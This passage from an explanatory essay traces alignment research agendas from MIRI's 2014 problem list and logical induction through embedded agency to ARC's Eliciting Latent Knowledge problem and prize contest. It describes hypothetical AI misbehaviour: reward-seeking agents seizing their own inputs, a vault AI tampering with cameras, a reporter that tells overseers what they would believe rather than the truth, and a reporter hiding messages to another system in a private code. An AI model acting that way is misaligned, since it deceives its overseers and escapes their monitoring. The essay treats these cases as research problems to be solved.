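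Simplicity is no easier to define. A world with short laws of physics could be enormous and contain the agent in one obscure corner. That world is simple if only the laws count, but it may be complicated if the student also counts the information needed to find the agent. The student must then decide how to score the agent. Counting correct predictions makes sense as long as the agent stays intact, but a world that contains the agent can also alter it or switch it off, so the student must also decide how to score predictions the agent does not survive to make.

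Two students could make these choices differently and each prove a correct theorem, with neither theorem refuting the other. The students would disagree about whose definitions should count as "naturalized induction," and a thesis committee would have to take a side or decide that it didn't matter.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's prediction scheme to an ideal agent, AIXI, that chooses actions to maximize a reward it receives as part of its observations. Soares and Fallenstein objected that such an agent would get the most reward by seizing control of its own inputs. Designers could instead score the state of the world, for example by how much diamond it contains, but they would then have to locate diamond in the agent's model of the world, which might not describe anything in terms of atoms. This is the ontology identification problem, the second on the list.

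Researchers are still proposing definitions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines joint AIXI, the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which treats the agent's own actions as the product of the same rules that produce its observations. According to the paper, people had usually assumed that this variant would fail but had not proved it, and the results are partly positive and partly negative. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also builds on Hutter's framework to define an ideally intelligent agent inside its environment. Because both papers start from AIXI, they are stronger evidence that the question has lasted than that anyone inherited it from MIRI.

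### Uncertainty about logic

MIRI had much more success with logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction*, a set of talk slides by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, contrasts two kinds of uncertainty. The chance that a ten-sided die will come up 7 is 10 percent, and a day of thinking will not change it. Someone might also start at 10 percent on whether the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7, but could get down to 1 percent after a day of thinking and to 0 with unlimited time.

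Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the rules of probability, a claim can never be less likely than something that implies it. A reasoner who followed these rules perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

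The agenda has two problems about this. The first, impossible possibilities, is about which alternatives a reasoner should consider. The usual answer is that each alternative labels every sentence of a formal language true or false without contradiction, and that an ideal reasoner spreads its probability over these labelings. The second, logical priors, is about how to spread that probability before the reasoner has seen any proofs. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic leave some sentences undecided, so many labelings are compatible with the axioms. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior that gives those labelings some probability and that a computer can approximate more and more closely.

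Hutter and three coauthors had defined an attractive logical prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer could approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had proposed two others, but neither seemed fully satisfactory to Soares and Fallenstein. They wrote that the problem was difficult because nobody yet knew which properties a logical prior should have or which it could have.

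### The logical induction criterion

Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI in 2015 and came up with the main idea of *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) on his walk to work, according to a public question session that MIRI (2016) held on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jessica Taylor, one of his four co-authors, said in the same session that MIRI's researchers had started with a vague problem and turned some of their thoughts into formal requirements. They proved that some combinations of requirements were possible and others impossible, then found a way to meet many of them at once.

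The idea adapts an old argument for the rules of probability, which is that people who break them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money (a Dutch book). This standard is too strict for logical claims, because a bookmaker can guarantee a win by knowing a theorem that the other person hasn't proved yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow their reasoner to lose some bets, and require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can profit from it forever.

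To make this precise, they treat probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

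A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit but never falls below some fixed amount. The possible values are those the holdings would have under every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits the proofs so far and respects words such as "and" and "not." The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

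For example, imagine a very slow program that always outputs an even number. Each day n brings a new sentence, "The output on input n is even," which nobody can prove until much later. The reasoner always charges 50 cents a share. A trader who has spotted the pattern might buy a share every day, but unproven shares could pile up, and one possible way of labeling the sentences true or false makes all of them false. The trader's possible losses would then have no limit, so this would not count as exploitation.

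A more careful trader buys one share for 50 cents and waits for the proof before buying another. It never has more than 50 cents at risk, and after a thousand rounds it is $500 ahead. A trader cannot keep profiting from a logical inductor this way forever, so the inductor's prices for new sentences in the series must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive.

By a similar argument, the price of each sentence eventually settles down. If one price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 20 cents each time without waiting for a proof.

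A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents seems to let traders exploit any price, since everyone should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at or above 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. They combine the traders into a single trader, which takes more of them into account each day, and calculate prices from which it cannot profit. Their main theorem is that this method produces a computable logical inductor for any deductive process.

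The criterion also implies, among many other things, that the prices obey the rules of probability in the limit. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Logical inductors also learn to treat their future prices as more reliable than their current ones. In the limit, they do at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor.

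### Whether logical induction solved the listed problem

The logical-priors problem, read literally, has an answer. The daily prices converge to limits that form a prior over logical sentences. This prior gives a nonzero probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, including standard arithmetic. It is harder to say whether the prior is also "satisfactory".

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a "partial solution" and say it isn't clear what would count as a satisfactory one. Instead, they list seventeen properties that people had proposed for a good reasoner. Logical inductors have twelve of them and lack three, and it is unclear whether they have the other two. The twelve are impressive because the researchers designed the algorithm for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that the other ten follow.

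One of the missing properties comes from Haim Gaifman, who proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim should approach certainty that it is true. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true but that the standard axioms can't prove it. A logical inductor's confidence in the conjecture won't approach 100 percent, no matter how many even numbers it checks. No method can be computable, be consistent in the limit, and have Gaifman's property. People who accept the same theorems can therefore disagree about whether the problem is solved, because someone who considers all three properties essential must conclude that it has no solution, while someone willing to give up Gaifman's can regard it as mostly solved.

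How complete the result looks also depends on which list a reader sees. A shortened account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists only the twelve properties that logical inductors have. The paper had limited space and still calls the solution partial, but a reader who saw only this version would find every listed property satisfied.

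The other two missing properties are practical. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the result, calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)." Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Because exploitation means unlimited profit, the criterion does not constrain the prices on any finite number of days. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions to work on, and a reasoner with limited time and a decision to make would need one.

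In the 2016 question session, Soares, who co-wrote both the agenda and the new paper, said he thought logical induction was "serious progress on two (maybe three)" of five big open problems he had named a year earlier. He had said then that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He did not claim that any was solved, and his five broad problems do not match the agenda's fifteen one for one, so his assessment does not show which problems in the table saw progress. According to MIRI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the paper important, while reviewers for the funder Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by preliminary results that led to it.

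This was the list's clearest success, but all five authors worked at MIRI, so it is weak evidence about whether outsiders would take up the problems. It also left open the related problem of logical counterfactuals, which requires reasoning about what would follow if a proven theorem were false. An agent needs such reasoning to compare its options, because it has to consider what would happen if its own program did something that the program provably does not do. People can often answer such questions sensibly, but in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how logical inductors handle these questions as "interesting but unclear."

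However, the criterion made more definite questions possible. For example, a theorist can consider only traders whose computing time grows no faster than n². Fewer traders can then exploit the reasoner's mistakes, so the reasoner learns less but can run faster. A student could prove how much faster it runs and which patterns it misses without first having to define good reasoning.

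## How MIRI regrouped and then left its own list

MIRI worked from the 2014 agenda alone for less than a year and a half. In May 2016, it announced a second agenda, and half of its team planned to spend most of the next year on it (MIRI, 2016). The 2014 agenda made no assumptions about how advanced AI would work, while the new one was about what theorists should do if advanced AI turned out to resemble the machine learning systems of the time, which learn their behavior from data.

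### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training examples don't settle how to classify something new.
- Robust human imitation: getting a system to imitate people at complicated tasks, such as answering questions.
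- Informed oversight: getting a system to help a person judge its work, for example by revealing that a story it wrote copies another.
- Generalizable environmental goals: getting a system to put a strawberry in the room instead of fooling its own sensors into detecting one.
- Conservative concepts: getting a system that has studied 100 burritos to make more of them, but not tiny ones that barely count.
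- Impact measures: getting a system to build a house without tearing down the neighbors' houses for materials.
- Mild optimization: getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal reasonably well.
- Averting instrumental incentives: designing a system that has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Some of these came from the 2014 list. Ambiguity identification kept its name, impact measures resemble domesticity, and corrigibility became part of averting instrumental incentives.

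Taylor and colleagues illustrate ambiguity identification with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. Active learning can avoid this mistake. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the photographs, including one based on the tank's shape and one based on brightness. These two give different labels to an American tank on a sunny day, so the system requests a label for such a picture from a person, and that label rules out the brightness hypothesis.

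Researchers had already proved that active learning works under certain conditions, but the proofs usually assumed either that the possible hypotheses were very simple or that new photographs would resemble the training ones. The second assumption fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that would hold despite such changes, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after some period.

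A student could start on this problem by trying to weaken an existing theorem's assumptions, which is easier than starting on naturalized induction. Other problems on the new list were no better defined than those of 2014. Mild optimization, for example, requires a definition of how hard a system is trying.

In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) said it took up the new agenda partly because doing so might encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment. But those researchers could also choose *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a rival agenda that researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published that year. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged a fair amount of overlap between the two. They said that their own topics were broader and less explored, and that they spent less time on areas where people could build on existing research. Such areas would probably have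 been useful to a new student.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In the same year, the funder Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI but found the research difficult to judge, so it organized a review of four papers and one unpublished result, logical induction. Each paper went to two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, from a group of Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Eight outsiders also took part, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk for the funder, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours on his own trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

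Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, so the reviewers looked closely at only a few of the fifteen problems. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had programmed a theorem prover to reason in a limited way about its own reliability. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

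The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought the same student would get much more done with supervision. This is discouraging for anyone considering a thesis on the 2014 list, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people qualified to assess the work, let alone supervise it.

The advisers also mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They thought solutions would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within two decades. That looks considerably more likely in 2026 than it did then. But all four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they had already chosen a different approach. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic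 about MIRI. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance tentative and gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had expected a cool reception. Nate Soares, by then its executive director, published his advance predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He had put the chance that outside reviewers would call a paper "good" at between 8 and 25 percent, depending on the paper, and at 10 percent for the one that became the exception. He had also proposed a paper about agents that learn to predict each other, which he gave at least a 40 percent chance, but it was not among the five results.

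In its public reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms mostly reasonable. Its main defense was that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction. One described a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100 percent. The other described a way to learn statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. MIRI found them interesting because the simplest methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and trying to combine those methods led to logical induction.

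One outside reviewer wrote that the importance of the first paper was "to a large extent a subjective question," and Soares said he agreed. He thought he and the advisers disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. A reviewer found gaps in one proof, and Taylor posted clarifications, but this hardly affected the argument about whether the work mattered.

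Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different idea of what MIRI was trying to produce. In comments he wrote before the review, he argued that most of the benefit came from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open." His example was the off switch, which people once joked might be dangerous to hold. Then Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI system indifferent to being switched off. It failed completely, but anyone who had seen it fail knew there was a problem to solve. Yudkowsky expected simple ideas like this, rather than difficult proofs, to win over future graduate students. The later history of the shutdown problem gives this view some support.

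MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that it wanted to offer $5 million in prizes for solving technical questions. It would fund them only from donations beyond what it needed for a yearly budget of $3 million to $4 million and enough savings for two more years. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. The prizes would have needed judges, and the review had shown how hard it was to find people who could recognize progress.

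### Dewey's assessment and a larger grant

Dewey set out his own view in 2017, covering only what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of the 2014 agenda that seeks a complete theory of good reasoning and decision-making. He agreed that existing theories, such as Solomonoff's and Hutter's, were unsatisfactory, and that it would be alarming to build advanced AI without enough understanding of what it was doing to be confident in it.

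But he thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems, assuming they had done little other alignment research. He lowered that to about 10 percent after allowing for alternatives, such as training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system.

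He also pointed out that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work. MIRI's distance from academia doesn't seem to explain this, because researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were already publishing on value specification and corrigibility, which come from other parts of the same agenda. This comparison is fairly persuasive because the problems had the same authors and the same reputation. It isn't decisive, because Dewey believed philosophers had overlooked a real advance in MIRI's decision theory, largely for social reasons. He accepted that AI researchers might be making a similar mistake but thought it unlikely.

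Soares replied that Dewey had mostly described MIRI's case fairly. He added that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty wasn't aimed at preventing one particular kind of failure. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with such uncertainty, so he expected a good theory of it to help prevent many kinds. This makes the work harder to assess, since no single experiment or failure would show whether the theory worked.

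Dewey still favored supporting MIRI at roughly its existing size. Open Philanthropy later increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, largely because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, though most of its advisers remained skeptical. One review was apparently enough to increase the grant, which suggests that few people could give this work credit that others would recognize.

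### The regrouping of 2018

In March 2018, MIRI replaced the agenda's categories. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) scores MIRI's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and gives its researchers' earlier predictions.

| Old category | New category | Progress in 2015, 2016, 2017 | Predicted for the same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Embedded world-models | 5, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 2 |
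| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Mostly robust delegation | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Error tolerance | Mostly robust delegation | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Value specification | Mostly robust delegation | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
| None | Subsystem alignment | No score | No prediction |
| None | Other | No score | No prediction |

MIRI warned that the new categories made its predictions look better than they were. In 2016 it had expected little progress on Vingean reflection and modest progress on error tolerance and value specification, but the reverse happened. These predictions were off by three, two and one points. Because the errors went in opposite directions, they largely canceled out when MIRI combined the categories under robust delegation, which had a predicted score of 3 and an actual score of 4.

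The mistakes also matter to a student choosing a problem. In August 2016, MIRI had given Vingean reflection a lower priority because it doubted that much easy progress was left. MIRI could not tell a few months ahead which parts of its own list would yield results, and a student would have had less to go on.

Error tolerance and value specification were the main subjects of the machine-learning agenda, but neither scored above 2 in any year. By 2018 the agenda had no category of its own, and MIRI planned to count progress on it under "other" if that progress had little to do with agent foundations. But the scores cover only MIRI's work, not what the Berkeley researchers had achieved on the same subjects, and they leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

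A reader could still trace most of the old categories to the new ones, so the revision partly meets the test of saying openly what changed. The fifteen individual questions were harder to trace. For example, the problem of multi-level world-models moved from value specification to embedded world-models. MIRI first called that category "naturalized world-models" and edited the post in November to rename it.

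### Embedded agency

Later in 2018, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski introduced the new categories more fully in "Embedded Agency." An embedded agent, like the predictor in naturalized induction, is part of the world it is trying to understand and change. It has no sharp boundary around it, is smaller than its world, has to reason about itself, and is made of parts that may work against one another.

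Four groups of problems follow from this. The agent needs a model of a world that contains it and is too large to fit inside it (embedded world-models). It has to compare actions even though its own choice is one of the facts about that world (decision theory). It needs some way to trust any more capable successor it builds (robust delegation). And it has to keep its internal processes from pursuing goals of their own (subsystem alignment).

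The new framework explains better than the 2014 agenda why the problems belong together. A student puzzled by naturalized induction can see why someone who cares about it might also care about trust between agents. But it gives a student even less to prove, because its groups are much broader than the original fifteen questions.

### Deconfusion

In November 2018, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI worked on embedded agency mainly for "deconfusion", rather than to obtain solutions that engineers could use. He described deconfusion as becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." As an example, he recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. According to Soares, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about such questions. By age 20 he was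 not, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because others had since worked out better concepts that he could learn.

Soares argued that AI safety needed the same kind of progress. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked, and people now pursue goals, such as eating ice cream, that don't match what evolution selected for. AI developers might similarly build a very capable system by trial and error and find that it has goals they did not intend. To prevent this, they would need to aim the system precisely, and he did not think anyone could yet precisely define "optimization" or "aiming".

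Soares gave an example of how hard it is even to state the difficulty. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, so it seems to pose less danger than one that reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world requires. An ancient hunter who believed in forest spirits could do it, although his picture of the world was badly wrong. Soares suspected that such questions were confused. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," he wrote, and MIRI did not yet know how to name this one.

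If he was right, a stable list of problems would have been a bad sign in 2018, because it would have meant that researchers were still using the concepts they had started with. Hilbert's tenth problem, which could not be solved until mathematicians had defined a procedure, gives this idea some historical support. But they could check that definition against many examples, and several independent definitions agreed. Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. A researcher who feels less confused may also have just become used to the confusion.

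Deconfusion is also hard to get credit for. Soares complained that no venue in AI seemed to welcome papers that said, in effect, "we used to be confused about this and now we are a little less confused." Such results tend to sound obvious once someone states them. A professor might still value them, but a student needs results that examiners can recognize as valuable even if they never shared the confusion.

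### The decision not to publish

In 2017, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares began a separate line of research that involved writing software to test their intuitions. Among other things, they hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent that would produce systems people could understand. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, by repeated small adjustments. Soares's 2018 update also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

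Soares worried in particular that insights about alignment might help people build more capable AI. Some would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation without making it faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which isn't directly used to recognize pictures of cats but helped researchers develop the systems that recognize them. It would be hard to tell in advance which were which. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider the consequences of publishing each idea, and that writing for outsiders took time away from research.

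These reasons are coherent, but the policy was bad for anyone who wanted to use MIRI's problems. Topologists can learn from an update or a paper that someone has solved a Kirby problem. Soares said in the same update that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, a question from the agenda about agents that build successors they can trust. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually." Until it appeared, a student could not check the solution or build on it.

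A student who commented below Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) was in almost this position. The student was planning a dissertation on low impact, mild optimization and corrigibility, all of which MIRI had listed as problems, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. The comment shows that problems from MIRI's lists could appeal to a doctoral student, though it doesn't prove that the student found them there. Another commenter pointed out that future researchers were probably reading MIRI's published work to find out whether they were suited to the field, and asked MIRI to post rough notes whenever that was safe.

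Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including more trouble recruiting and less feedback from outsiders. He also acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few people elsewhere who cared about the same problems. They were the people most likely to inherit a list. MIRI continued to publish some research, including work on embedded agency.

### From research to public communication

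In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said that its private research had made less progress than expected and that it was scaling the work back. Soares wrote in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new research directions, begun in 2017, had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to continue. He was not judging agent foundations, which produced the public work MIRI found most interesting that year, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment.

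However, MIRI's leaders did not return to the 2014 list. They let researchers follow their own ideas but thought no direction was promising enough to concentrate on. By the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders were pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and they had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

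The agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), the team's members would continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team, that he had been out of work for a little over a month, and that he had not yet found funding.

A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI development would stop supporting research on the problems people were supposed to solve during the pause. The question is reasonable, but a nonprofit with limited money might decide that nobody will get to use the research unless the pause happens first. MIRI no longer had a team for the central problems on the list it had published. Some of the researchers who had worked on them went on to write their own lists.

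## Eliciting latent knowledge: one problem and a prize contest

In December 2021, ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented one problem, whereas MIRI had presented fifteen. It explained the problem with a single running example and invited readers to join a research game that Christiano, Cotra and Xu had been playing among themselves. Unlike MIRI's problems, it did not require newcomers to start by clarifying "agency" or "corrigibility", or by working out a theory of counterfactuals. The three expected some of those questions to come up eventually, but thought they would be easier to answer once a concrete case required an answer.

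### The vault and the two reporters

The example is a vault that holds a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions with the highest-rated footage.

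Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want them to have to keep doing this to protect the diamond from their own security system.

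They wanted the owners to be able to ask questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In this example, ELK is the problem of training a second component, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer them. The obvious way to train it is on situations so simple that people are certain what happened. For example, a weaker AI system could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be easy to see. A reporter that answers correctly in these situations might also be honest when people can't tell what happened.

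Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's model of the world. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into a phrase such as "in the robber's bag." The human simulator instead takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

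| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data, so training does not select for the translator. If people labeled even a few training cases wrongly, training would select for the simulator, which copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem arises without them. With a human simulator in place, the vault system would again do best by finding thefts that nobody could notice.

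### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers looked for a solution by playing a game with two roles.

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training ought to produce there.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead.
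5. The builder can object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new story, and if it fails, the builder needs a new proposal. The story can be unlikely. In most of the published rounds, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Christiano and colleagues admit that a real model would be much messier, but no law of logic or physics rules out a predictor that works this way, so a method that fails on it fails the worst-case standard.

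Several of the builder's proposals try to improve the training data. In one, people operate the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and then label the footage according to what they did. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth. An ordinary viewer might not think to check that one, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred. This reporter would answer correctly in training but would still miss a theft that relied on something people don't understand, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors.

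The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more science. But a solution can use only slightly more computation than the vault system would need without it, since developers would have a reason to choose the unsafe system if the safe one needed much more. Training a predictor might uncover facts about the world with less computation than any process people can follow, so people might never catch up within that limit.

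Christiano and colleagues concluded that the builder would have to consider how a reporter works as well as what it answers. One of their proposals is to train the reporter to minimize its errors plus a penalty for the length of its description. Neither the human simulator nor the translator makes errors on the training data, so training would choose the one with the shorter description. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of what people believe and how they draw conclusions, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the translator's description is therefore shorter, training would produce the translator.

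The breaker then imagines a much larger predictor that represents only the physical fields that make up atoms. To find a diamond, the translator has to assemble atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and solid objects from molecules, so its dictionary grows to 200 pages. The simulator still takes 100 pages because people's beliefs have not changed. Training now produces the simulator because it is shorter.

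The builder can reply that a reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, needs only one entry from the dictionary, but that entry could also grow past 100 pages. The builder can also object that the physical world is only finitely complicated. Christiano and colleagues agree and concede that the physics example isn't very realistic. The breaker still wins the round, because other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and human ones might make the dictionary just as long. Finding the right dictionary, which ARC also called ontology identification, is closely related to the problem of that name that was second on MIRI's 2014 list.

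Another proposal relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to calculate whether a theft happens before it can calculate what the camera shows later, so training could penalize reporters that depend on the later calculations. The breaker imagines a robber who disables the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the camera is disabled, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet calculated whether the robber takes it. The dishonest reporter can therefore answer sooner than the honest one.

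### What would count as a solution

To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. An outsider can therefore check a refutation fairly easily, and can follow the argument about the 200-page dictionary without knowing ARC's private opinions. This is an advantage over naturalized induction, where theorists had no agreed way to show that a proposed definition had failed.

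It is much harder to tell when somebody has succeeded. A builder can't prove that a strategy works the way a mathematician proves a conjecture, and can only wait until the breakers can't think of another counterexample. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a strategy with no counterexample they could think of "despite trying hard", and an outsider can't easily judge how hard they have tried. They also had no formal definition of knowledge. They expected a debate about what a model "really knows" once proposals were good enough for the question to matter, and argued that they could postpone it because every proposal so far had failed in obvious ways. This seems a reasonable way to make progress, but although a single round of the game is close to a truth-valued problem, deciding whether the game is over still requires a definition. One reader of ARC's contest announcement asked to see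 a strategy that would solve ELK if the amount of computation did not matter, partly to learn what success would look like.

Christiano and colleagues chose the worst-case standard partly to save time on experiments, and partly because they feared that a method might work for AI systems with roughly human ability and then fail before anyone had time to replace it. A contestant who later reviewed their work thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and wondered whether ARC would keep its standard if very advanced AI were two years away.

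This objection is strong for a developer who has to choose among imperfect methods. It matters less to a researcher who wants to know where each method fails. Christiano and colleagues expected that knowledge to be useful even if no worst-case solution exists. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

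### The contest

In January 2022, ARC offered prizes for strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (*Prizes for ELK proposals*, 2022). An entrant could win $5,000 with a strategy that none of the existing counterexamples defeated, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. A strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if ARC needed a new idea to defeat it. ARC said it would also reward some ideas it had already thought of, because it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

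Entrants had to deal with nine features of the situations that had defeated earlier proposals. One was that no action after the tampering might ever reveal a problem, because a convincing simulation had replaced everything the cameras would have shown. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might also post a counterexample, which later entries then had to handle too. ARC judged the entries itself "at our discretion" and warned that the rules weren't fully precise.

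Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy and sat on ARC's board, encouraged others to enter. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he pointed out that the contest asked for one "move and counter-move" instead of progress on an ill-defined goal, and gave entrants several examples to learn from. He spent 20 to 30 hours on his own entries. As a board member he was ineligible for a prize, but ARC judged that his entries would otherwise have earned $15,000. Karnofsky was not excited about them as solutions, but felt he understood the report well enough to criticize its details. His experience suggests that the contest was good training and that a prize was weak evidence of progress on ELK.

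ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000.

Smaller figures also circulate because ARC announced some winners early. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) covers the 30 proposals, from 25 people, submitted before January 14. Eight of them received a total of $70,000. The final totals probably include this round, in which case another 167 proposals arrived in the last month or so and earned $204,000. ARC also paid $11,000 for ideas that four people had suggested before the contest. One of the four was David Dalrymple (davidad), whose later list of core problems the *Shallow Review* drew on.

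After the contest, ARC grouped the proposals by strategy and published counterexamples in *ELK prize results* (2022). One group of proposals was meant to detect the human simulator from its internal activity. A reporter that imitates human reasoning must contain a description of that reasoning, so access to its internal activity should help a second model predict what people will do. Training could penalize reporters for being useful in this way. Another group rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI system. A dishonest reporter could get around this by passing the second system information in a private code, hidden in its answers to questions that people can't check.

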